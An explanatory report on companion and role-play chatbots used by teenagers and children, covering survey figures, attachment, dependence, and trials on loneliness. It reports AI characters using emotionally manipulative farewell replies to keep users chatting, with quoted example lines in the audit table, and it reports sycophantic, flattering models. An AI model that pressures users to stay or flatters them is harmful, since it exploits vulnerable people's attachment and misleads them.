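# Companion and Role-Play Chatbots for Young Users: Safety Risks, Emotional Dependence and the Case for Labelling AI Characters

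## What are companion and role-play chatbots, and who uses them?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. A role-play chatbot speaks as a particular character in a story or relationship that develops as the user writes. The two overlap a good deal. For example, someone who spends an evening on an adventure with an invented knight may come back the next day to tell the knight about trouble at school. Both kinds of chatbot use an AI character with a name, a picture, a backstory and a way of speaking. A large language model, the same sort of text-generating program that powers ChatGPT, produces the character's replies.

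Chatbots existed as early as the 1960s, when a program called ELIZA answered typed remarks by following fixed rules. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) attribute newer companion chatbots to language models' ability to keep up a consistent persona in open-ended conversation, with few or no examples to work from.

### How an AI character is made

A language model continues a stretch of text with words that are likely to come next. It has no fixed name or personality. The operator, the company that offers the chatbot, supplies these in a document that its software assembles before every reply. The document usually opens with the operator's rules, such as a ban on sexual content. Next is the persona, a description that runs from one line to several pages and often includes sample dialogue. Sample dialogue tends to fix a voice better than adjectives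 do because the model continues the patterns in its input. After the persona come the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The model writes what the character would plausibly say next, the app displays it, and the software adds it to the document for the next reply.

Changing a character's written description can change how a chatbot replies, even when the underlying model stays the same. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her maths exam. If the description is "Corvin, 300 years old, keeper of a lighthouse at the edge of the world. Gruff, fond of riddles", the model might have Corvin grumble that he needed forty years to count the stars and got them wrong twice. If it is "Corvin, 19, your boyfriend. Teasing, a little jealous, texts in lower case", he may answer that he hates seeing her sad and wants her to stay up and talk to him. If it is "Dr Corvin, psychologist, 15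 years' experience, calm and warm", the reply may ask how long she has felt like a failure. Dr Corvin's experience exists only in the description, and he has no training, licence or duty of confidentiality.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long relationship it eventually loses access to the earliest messages. Many operators store notes (the user's name, her sister's name, last week's argument) and add the relevant ones back to the text the model receives, so the character appears to remember. A speech program can read the replies aloud, and an image generator can draw the character. Some operators also train the model further on conversations so that it stays in character or gets better ratings from users.

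On many services, users write the personas themselves. Ma and colleagues analysed 22,374 online discussions among users of one such service, Character.AI, and describe people who shape the character's personality and direct the scene while also acting in it. This matters for labelling because a person who has written a character's backstory already knows it is an AI and may become attached to it anyway, while someone who gets a message from an unfamiliar profile on a social network may not know the profile is an AI. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

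### Where people meet AI characters

Replika, on the market since 2017, is the standard example of a dedicated companion app, one built entirely around the user's relationship with a chatbot. Each user gets one companion, names it, chooses its looks and keeps talking to it for months or years.

Character.AI users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. By 2025, according to Ma and colleagues, they had made 18 million. Visitors browse categories such as "Fantasy" or search for popular characters, many of which come from existing fiction such as *Harry Potter* and the *Call of Duty* games. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also lists celebrities, children's cartoon characters and personas that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The range is so wide and hard to police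 because the company doesn't have to write the characters itself.

Social platforms now host AI characters alongside human accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched AI Studio in 2024 to let people build characters for others to message. These characters appear in the same inbox as the user's friends, with similar names and profile pictures. If users do mistake AI characters for people, they are more likely to do so here than in an app they installed to talk to an AI.

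The last setting is the general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which can serve as a companion without a persona. One child in a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." These assistants also reach far more teenagers than the specialist products. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, citing a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reports that 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI. Rules that cover only apps marketed as companions would therefore miss a lot of companion use.

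### How the products earn money

Most of these products offer basic chat for free and charge for extras. Replika has sold subscriptions that unlock voice calls and the option of making the companion a romantic partner. Character.AI has sold a monthly plan and carried advertisements. Meta gets almost all of its revenue from advertising, so its characters make money by keeping people on the platform.

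All of these companies benefit when users spend more time chatting, though for different reasons. Advertisers pay for views, and a longer visit leaves room for more ads. A subscriber who talks to the same character every night has a reason not to cancel, especially since the operator holds the character's memories and the subscriber cannot easily move them to a rival. Conversations are also valuable for training models. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media report on teenagers (Robb and Mann, 2025), quotes Character.AI's terms as of June 2025, which gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to store, modify and "commercialize" what users submitted.

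The incentive to lengthen conversations is limited because every reply uses computing power, so a customer on a flat fee who chats all day costs the operator more than one who chats for ten minutes. Character.AI's parent company was in bankruptcy proceedings in 2026 despite a huge audience. The revenue model also cannot show whether a particular company built its characters to be hard to leave, which would require evidence about their design.

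### What users are looking for

Teenagers' own answers suggest that they use companions mainly for fun. Robb and Mann let the 758 companion users in their sample pick up to three reasons. Entertainment was the most common at 30%, and boys chose it more often than girls (37% against 24%). Curiosity about the technology followed at 28%, then advice at 18%. The reasons that worry adults were slightly less common. 17% liked having someone always available to talk to, 14% liked not being judged, and 12% said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family.

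People who use Character.AI for fun are often writing a form of fiction. Ma and colleagues identified five motives that users discussed, including fandom and social fulfilment, and they call the service a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people try out roles and feelings with a partner who is not human. They studied the top-ranking posts in one Reddit forum, so their sample over-represents enthusiasts. They also repeat a figure from earlier work, that users often spend up to two hours a day with these companions. This calls for the same caution, because "up to" describes the heaviest use and is little guide to how long the typical user spends.

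Some people also use companions for social practice, and their survey answers are fairly encouraging. In Robb and Mann's sample, 39% of users said they had carried a social skill from a companion into real life, most often how to start a conversation. Girls reported this more than boys. Another 60% said they did not use companions for practice.

Young people also use chatbots for comfort, including chatbots that don't play a character. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas said he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. In the 2025 survey, a third of companion users had at some point discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person.

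### How many young people use them

The best-known figure, from Robb and Mann, is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, but it is easy to misread. Later surveys used different questions and samples. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's findings by what teenagers use AI for. Common Sense Media ran two surveys, with different samples, that include children as young as nine. One was published as *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and the other in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed students in schools that take part in its programmes, so its sample is not nationally representative.

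| Source | Whom it covers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "AI companions", including ChatGPT or Claude used as one | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Chatbots, by purpose; no companion category | 64% any chatbot; 16% casual conversation; 12% emotional support or advice |
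| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini; no companion category | 58% at ages 9–12; 71% at 13–15; 77% at 16–17 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Chatbots and companions together, in free time | Nearly half at ages 9–12; 77% of teenagers |
| Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students, October 2025–April 2026 | Companionship, as one purpose among several | More than one in ten |

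The first two rows seem inconsistent, because more teenagers had used a "companion" in spring 2025 than had used any chatbot that autumn. The samples differ, but the definition of "companion" probably explains most of the difference. Robb and Mann's respondents first read that companions are "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", and then that ChatGPT could count too. The examples included talking through feelings and getting a different perspective on something tough, so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT what to do about a quarrel could truthfully report having used a companion.

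In the same survey, 33% of all teenagers used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship. This included 18% of all teenagers who used them for conversation practice, 12% for emotional or mental health support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romance or flirting. The last two figures are a better starting point than the 72% for estimating how many American teenagers had an AI friend or partner in 2025.

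The data on younger children are less clear. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion", rising to 55% at age 11 and 73% at 13, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. But that category includes both homework helpers and virtual boyfriends, so the figures don't show how many children used companions. The March survey is more informative because it asked what children used AI for. Among 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI, 29% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Since 81% of that age group use AI, that is a little under a quarter of all children that age. Among older AI users, the share who had done so rises to 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 to 17.

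Those teenage figures are about three times Pew's 12% for emotional support or advice, measured only half a year earlier. Growth may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked about help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) gives their result as 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year before, and a rise of six points in a year cannot account for a threefold difference in six months. "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" covers more than "emotional support", and the March survey counted people who did it less than once a month.

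Recent headlines also need careful reading. NPR reported from the Jed Foundation's survey that nearly two-thirds of students turn to chatbots for homework and also for company or help during stress, worry or loneliness. The foundation's own preview had put companionship, counted separately, at just over one in ten. Young adults also turn to chatbots for support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey that February.

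Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, a substantial minority have talked to one about their feelings, and perhaps one in ten, still a very large number, treat one as a friend or partner.

### Attachment, dependence and anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. People can do this while knowing what the thing is. They scold their cars, and a user can know that Corvin is software and still feel that they hurt him with a sharp remark.

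Attachment is a felt emotional bond with a character, and is not in itself harmful. Readers grieve for people in novels, and children love stuffed animals, usually with no ill effect and often with some comfort. Of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, which at least shows that most teenagers who use these products also have a social life. Whether an attachment does harm depends on things like what the character says in a crisis, what the operator does with the bond, and what the user gives up for it.

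Emotional dependence is an unhealthy bond in which a user relies on a character to manage feelings, finds that reliance hard to reduce, and lets it crowd out other relationships or activities. A girl who looks forward to her nightly role-play with a character is attached to it, but she has become dependent if she stops answering her friends and cannot calm down when the app is offline. Surveys rarely measure all the parts of dependence. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, said a month without it would be hard. But the question covered every kind of AI, so a child who dreaded writing essays unaided would have given the same answer as one who could not bear to lose a companion character.

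## How does talking to an AI character lead to attachment?

Attachment to an AI character tends to build over weeks of ordinary conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users by Skjuve and colleagues. The users' relationships with the chatbots mostly grew the way psychologists think human ones do, with people revealing something minor, getting a kind response, and then revealing something more private. Users differed a lot in how much they disclosed.

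### From the first message to a shared past

Attachment starts with availability. Suppose the girl who failed her maths exam wants to talk about it at two in the morning. Her friends are asleep and she doesn't want to wake her parents, but Corvin answers within seconds. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed Reddit posts that appear to come from teenagers. One poster valued getting support at once instead of waiting for permission or an appointment. If the chatbot is there whenever the girl most wants comfort, she will get used to turning to it, even if it comforts her no better than a friend would.

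The replies also fit what she wrote. Corvin can respond to news of her exam, which a character in a novel can't do. And she has to give little in return. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots appeal because they remove the fear of rejection and the duty to return support.

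Private matters are easier to raise when so little is at stake. Another of the Reddit posters could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge. Studies that Namvarpour and colleagues review also found that people disclose more deeply to a chatbot when its messages describe feelings of its own, even though these are invented. Once the girl has told Corvin something she has told nobody else, and he has taken it well, it is easier to tell him the next secret than to tell a friend, who would need the whole story. Disclosure also brings people closer to each other, but a friend sometimes reacts badly or changes the subject.

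Memory turns these conversations into a shared history. Stored notes let Corvin ask on Friday how the resit went. Users maintain much of this history themselves. Posters corrected details the software had lost, kept biographies of their characters and copied old conversations into new accounts. After months of this, the history is hard to replace. One poster thought a copy of the character on another service would not feel like the same companion.

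Unlike someone reading a romance, a role-player takes part in the relationship. She writes her own lines as the girlfriend, patient or apprentice, and the character answers her. This can be useful, and posters described trying out pronouns, explaining a panic attack through an invented scene, and practising romantic conversation before telling a crush how they felt. Some also noticed their own personality becoming more like the one they played, and one sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or offline.

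Namvarpour and colleagues argue that these features together produce "perceived reciprocity", the sense that the character gives something back. Companion chatbots can answer users and also have a rich personality and lasting memory. ELIZA could answer its users but had no lasting biography or memory, while a film hero has a rich personality but can't answer. The researchers offer perceived reciprocity as a way of studying attachment and have not tested whether it causes attachment.

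### Why knowing it is software does not prevent attachment

One poster knew that the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot. Reminding the poster that it was not real would therefore not have helped.

People become attached to AI characters partly out of habit. They are used to talking with others who take turns, use their names and say "I", and they respond to those cues in much the same way when a program produces them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was horrified at how readily users credited his simple script with understanding. Users can also get much of what the conversation offers without believing that the program understands them. For example, putting a fear into words can be a relief whether they are talking to a person or a program.

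What people learn about a chatbot can change their relationship with it. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built and given conversational goals that participants didn't know about. "It has a mind of its own," one participant said. The researchers then showed participants Day's instructions and the profiles it had kept on them. Some felt more in control, and others were disenchanted. They already knew Day was a chatbot, but now they learned what its makers had told it to do, which an ordinary "this is an AI" notice leaves out. The study was small and included no teenagers, so it offers only a hint about what might work for them.

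### What comes from the model and what designers add

Any good language model writes fluent replies that fit the user's message. Most are also somewhat sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with and flatter the user. This comes largely from training, in which developers collect people's ratings of replies and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer, and people often prefer agreement. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model too flattering. A character that always takes the girl's side may seem more understanding than a friend who points out that she didn't revise.

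Designers add the persona, decide what the software remembers and control notifications. A language model writes only when software calls on it, so a "thinking of you" message on a locked phone comes from a system the operator set up to send it. Companies can also charge for closeness. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika's subscription, which included a romantic option, then cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. One of the Reddit posters kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

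The division between product design and model behaviour isn't clean, since operators can retrain the model too, and ChatGPT's default manner is a design decision. But it affects how problems can be fixed. An operator can switch off a notification or rewrite a jealous persona in an afternoon, while sycophancy is part of the model's behaviour and can appear in every product built on that model until someone retrains it.

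### Teenagers' accounts of overreliance

Namvarpour and colleagues have the most detailed material on how young users describe moving from support to dependence. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, searched them for terms related to attachment and overuse, and had a language model pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The model then extracted passages, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original text exactly, leaving 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped quotations with similar meanings, and two of the researchers reviewed the results and settled on 53 topics in seven overlapping groups.

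The largest group, with 1,730 posts, concerned the costs of reliance, such as guilt, stigma, lost study time and loss of control. Constant availability as a source of comfort followed with 1,553. The other groups covered:

- effects on offline relationships and wellbeing (844 posts)
- characters that slipped into sexual or stereotyped roles (801)
- role-play's influence on identity and memory (664)
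- dependence on the company's prices, updates and data practices (584)
- teenagers' particular vulnerability (401)

According to the researchers, the qualities that make a chatbot comforting also make it hard to give up. Users start to judge people against a character that is always attentive, and one poster found that real people now struggled to meet that standard. Users then neglect other parts of their lives. One person who used a chatbot almost every day was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another kept choosing the chatbot even though exams were close. By this stage, users may also rely on the character to stay calm. One poster had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. These problems may not show in a student's grades. One student did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher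 spoke.

These accounts show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are. Reddit users choose to post, and people in distress have more reason to write than people who had a pleasant chat. The search also gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping. The size of the "costs" group therefore depends partly on how the material was selected, as well as on what the teenagers experienced. Nobody checked the posters' ages, and the grouping software left 38% of the quotations unassigned.

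The researchers pieced together the path from comfort to dependence using posts from 3,523 users, barely more than one post each, so they could not follow any one teenager through that change. Some may have been isolated or unwell before they opened the app. The researchers accept that their data can't establish cause, and they call for studies that follow teenagers of known age over time.

### What happens when users try to leave

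*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined the moment when users say goodbye, to find out whether companion apps are designed to be hard to leave. In three sets of chat logs, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest ones. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

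The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellbeing app Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged each of the 1,200 replies, 200 per app. They classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average excluding Flourish.

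They then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who each chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows the audit and the experiment side by side. The audit percentages add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used several tactics.

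| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
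| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper puts the largest effect at 14 times, which fits the number of messages much better than the time spent, which rose by about 80 seconds. The promise of one more thing worked through curiosity, and with all the tactics anger led people to write more, often to tell Jessie off. Guilt explained none of the effect, and people weren't enjoying themselves more. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening.

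A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it evidently works without attachment. The experiments provide only limited evidence about teenagers, because the participants were adults, in their forties on average, who had only just met Jessie. Some of the young Reddit posters felt guilty about leaving characters they had known for much longer. No one has tested whether such lines lengthen a 15-year-old's nightly chats or deepen dependence over months.

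The audit doesn't establish what the companies intended either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a vampire character may grab the user's arm because its creator made it possessive. The model may also have learned this behavior from romantic fiction. But Flourish's clean record shows that operators can avoid such replies, and those that leave them in still benefit from them. In a last experiment, 1,137 adults read the replies and rated the app. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made them much more inclined to stop using it. The curiosity hook, which was the most effective tactic, did not, so a company has little commercial reason to remove it.

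### When a character changes or disappears

The clearest early case of users grieving over a changed character involved Replika. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

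De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from around the change. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, partly because people were posting far more. The share of posts that were negative also grew, from about a quarter to over a third. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total. They also surveyed 101 users, recruited on Reddit, who rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, though below a close family member. In a separate survey, users expected to mourn a Replika more than a favourite app or car, but less than a pet.

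The researchers' explanation is "identity discontinuity", meaning that users no longer see the companion as the same one after the update. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale if the companion turned cold, 39 if it turned cold but users could restore the old version, and 8 if nothing changed. In another experiment, users expected to mourn more even when the change was an upgrade, which let their companion love 600 other people at the same time. These are reactions to imagined events, but they fit what Replika's users wrote. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users are more likely to see an update as a loss when it changes several of the traits by which they recognise the companion.

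Users can feel the same grief over losing a general-purpose chatbot. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought the old model back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," using the name they had given their companion.

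*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, raises the possibility that the protest over GPT-4o was grief rather than a reasoned judgement about lost abilities. The posts suggest mixed motives. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to demand rights as those that didn't (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. In the 61,846 posts Wu collected over eight months, trust and relational continuity was the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o, but it appeared in only 37% of the posts that gave any reason. Writing style, user rights and the lack of a good substitute were nearly as common. Lai's sample came from just 381 accounts, and both samples consist of people who joined a campaign, so neither can show how many ChatGPT users were attached.

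Evidence from many platforms suggests that these two cases are not isolated. Do and colleagues compiled 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. For 19 of these events, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the two weeks after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, by more than would be expected from unrelated forums. The rise was generally larger when the change stopped users from interacting with the companion as they had before. The data describe whole forums, so they can't show that any particular person became ill.

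Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory reason, including Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s. A measure that protects some users can therefore distress others who are already attached. Warning them seems to reduce this distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

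## Does using AI companions make young people lonelier or more dependent?

Young people who use AI as a friend tend to be lonelier than those who don't, according to a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that a third of respondents had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most companion users must therefore have had one too, since the 7% without one could make up at most about a fifth of companion users.

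Because Gallup questioned each person only once, its researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain both.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose the girl who talks to Corvin every night is lonely. The chats may be causing it, by taking up evenings she would otherwise spend with friends, or by getting her so used to a patient listener that her friends start to seem like hard work. Her loneliness may also have led her to the app. Perhaps her friends drifted off in September and she downloaded it in October because nobody else was replying. Or something else, such as depression, a house move or constant rows at home, may have caused both the loneliness and the nightly chats. In that case, taking the app away would not make her less lonely.

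Some of Gallup's findings point to background circumstances. Having no trusted adult outside the family stood out as a characteristic of young people who had no friendships of the kinds Gallup asked about. This held after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and how well the young people got on with their parents. Loneliness was also more common among people who often talked online to strangers or online-only friends, so the pattern isn't limited to AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report on what appears to be the same survey, adds that well-being had more to do with safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than with online habits.

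Loneliness can be both a cause and an effect of using AI companions, even in the same person. A boy may open the app because he is lonely, spend less time with classmates because he is using it, and become lonelier.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign half of several hundred teenagers to use a companion for a few months and give the rest something equally time-consuming to do. Random assignment should make depression and family trouble about equally common in both groups, so if one group ended up lonelier, the companion would be the likely reason. The comparison group matters because loneliness also changes without a companion, for instance between the start of term and the holidays. The researchers would need to keep measuring loneliness after the novelty had worn off, and again some months after the experiment ended.

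Researchers would find it hard to justify giving distressed 14-year-olds a product that might harm them. They can instead pay people who already use AI to stop for a while, or survey the same people repeatedly to see whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. In such surveys, a hidden cause such as a parent's illness could still change both. The trials described below recruited adults or university students.

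### Relief that fades by the next day

The best evidence that companions ease loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). The study randomly assigned adults to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness before and after. The table gives their scores, where higher means lonelier. An effect size is the change divided by the ordinary spread in people's scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

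| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 (lonelier) |

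The chatbot worked about as well as a stranger did, and it worked on people who knew it was a chatbot. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a check question that many seem to have found confusing. The results held when the researchers included them.

They then ran a longer version, in which 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by about six points on average, an effect size of 0.20. But from one day to the next, loneliness in the chat group fell by only about one point, so most of each day's relief had gone by the following session. The comparison group improved at least as fast without a chatbot, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, daily questions about their feelings came across as caring. After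 a chat, people scored about five and a half points lower than the comparison group, so before each chat the two groups were roughly level. The chats evidently relieved loneliness for a while, but the experiment gives no sign that a week of them leaves people less lonely the rest of the time.

A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia reached a similar result. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat every day with a companion chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, or write a sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

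This is compatible with the 15-minute experiment, because a questionnaire at the end of a fortnight would miss relief that lasts an hour or two. A texting partner in the same year at the same university might also become a friend to have lunch with, which the chatbot could not. The students were much closer in age to teenagers than the people in that experiment, whose average age was 41.

### Users who say companions help them

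Many users describe longer-term benefits. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users and 135 non-users. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users rated their Replika's effect on their social interactions at 5.2 on average, and its effect on their relationships with family and friends at 4.8. Non-users, asked to imagine having a Replika, expected it to do harm. Some of the alarm about companions may therefore come from people who misjudge what using one is like.

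Still, "neutral" was the most common answer to both questions. The researchers also found their participants on a Reddit forum for Replika fans, so they probably missed people who had left because the app made them miserable.

Reviews in Apple's App Store have the same weakness, though there are far more of them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* includes an analysis of 14,440 reviews of Replika. Nearly a fifth mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews, and 89% of the Replika reviews that mentioned it were positive. Of those that mentioned loneliness, 22% also described feeling heard, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviews. Feeling heard has some value even if it doesn't change a loneliness score, especially for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

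*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 90% of the student Replika users in one study were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. The paper suggests that a companion may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The gap also strongly suggests that lonely people seek companions out. Using a companion would have to increase loneliness enormously to produce a gap that large on its own, and none of the trials has found an effect of that size.

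### What happens over weeks and months

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is one of the few trials to compare a real companion app with an activity without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, but a large one, good or bad, should have shown up.

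Participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see more humanlike qualities in Replika, and those who saw more of these qualities reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers measured the size of this impact separately from whether it was positive or negative, so a greater impact could be either. Because they didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed, these links can't establish what caused what.

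The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the largest of the experiments, does not prove that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, though people often cite it as proof. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and whether they talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and there was no comparison group without one.

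On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group that stayed off chatbots, so the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT caused these changes, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than others who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to chat, so someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and been lonelier at the end, even if the chatting itself had no effect.

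The differences in the randomised comparisons were small and somewhat surprising. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, although voice is more humanlike. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Even these comparisons need care, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned format itself affected (about 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice). The adjustment may therefore partly undo the benefit of randomising.

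A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which is a small effect. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one from the two-week group would be less lonely about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Two weeks after the 14 days ended, when people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations.

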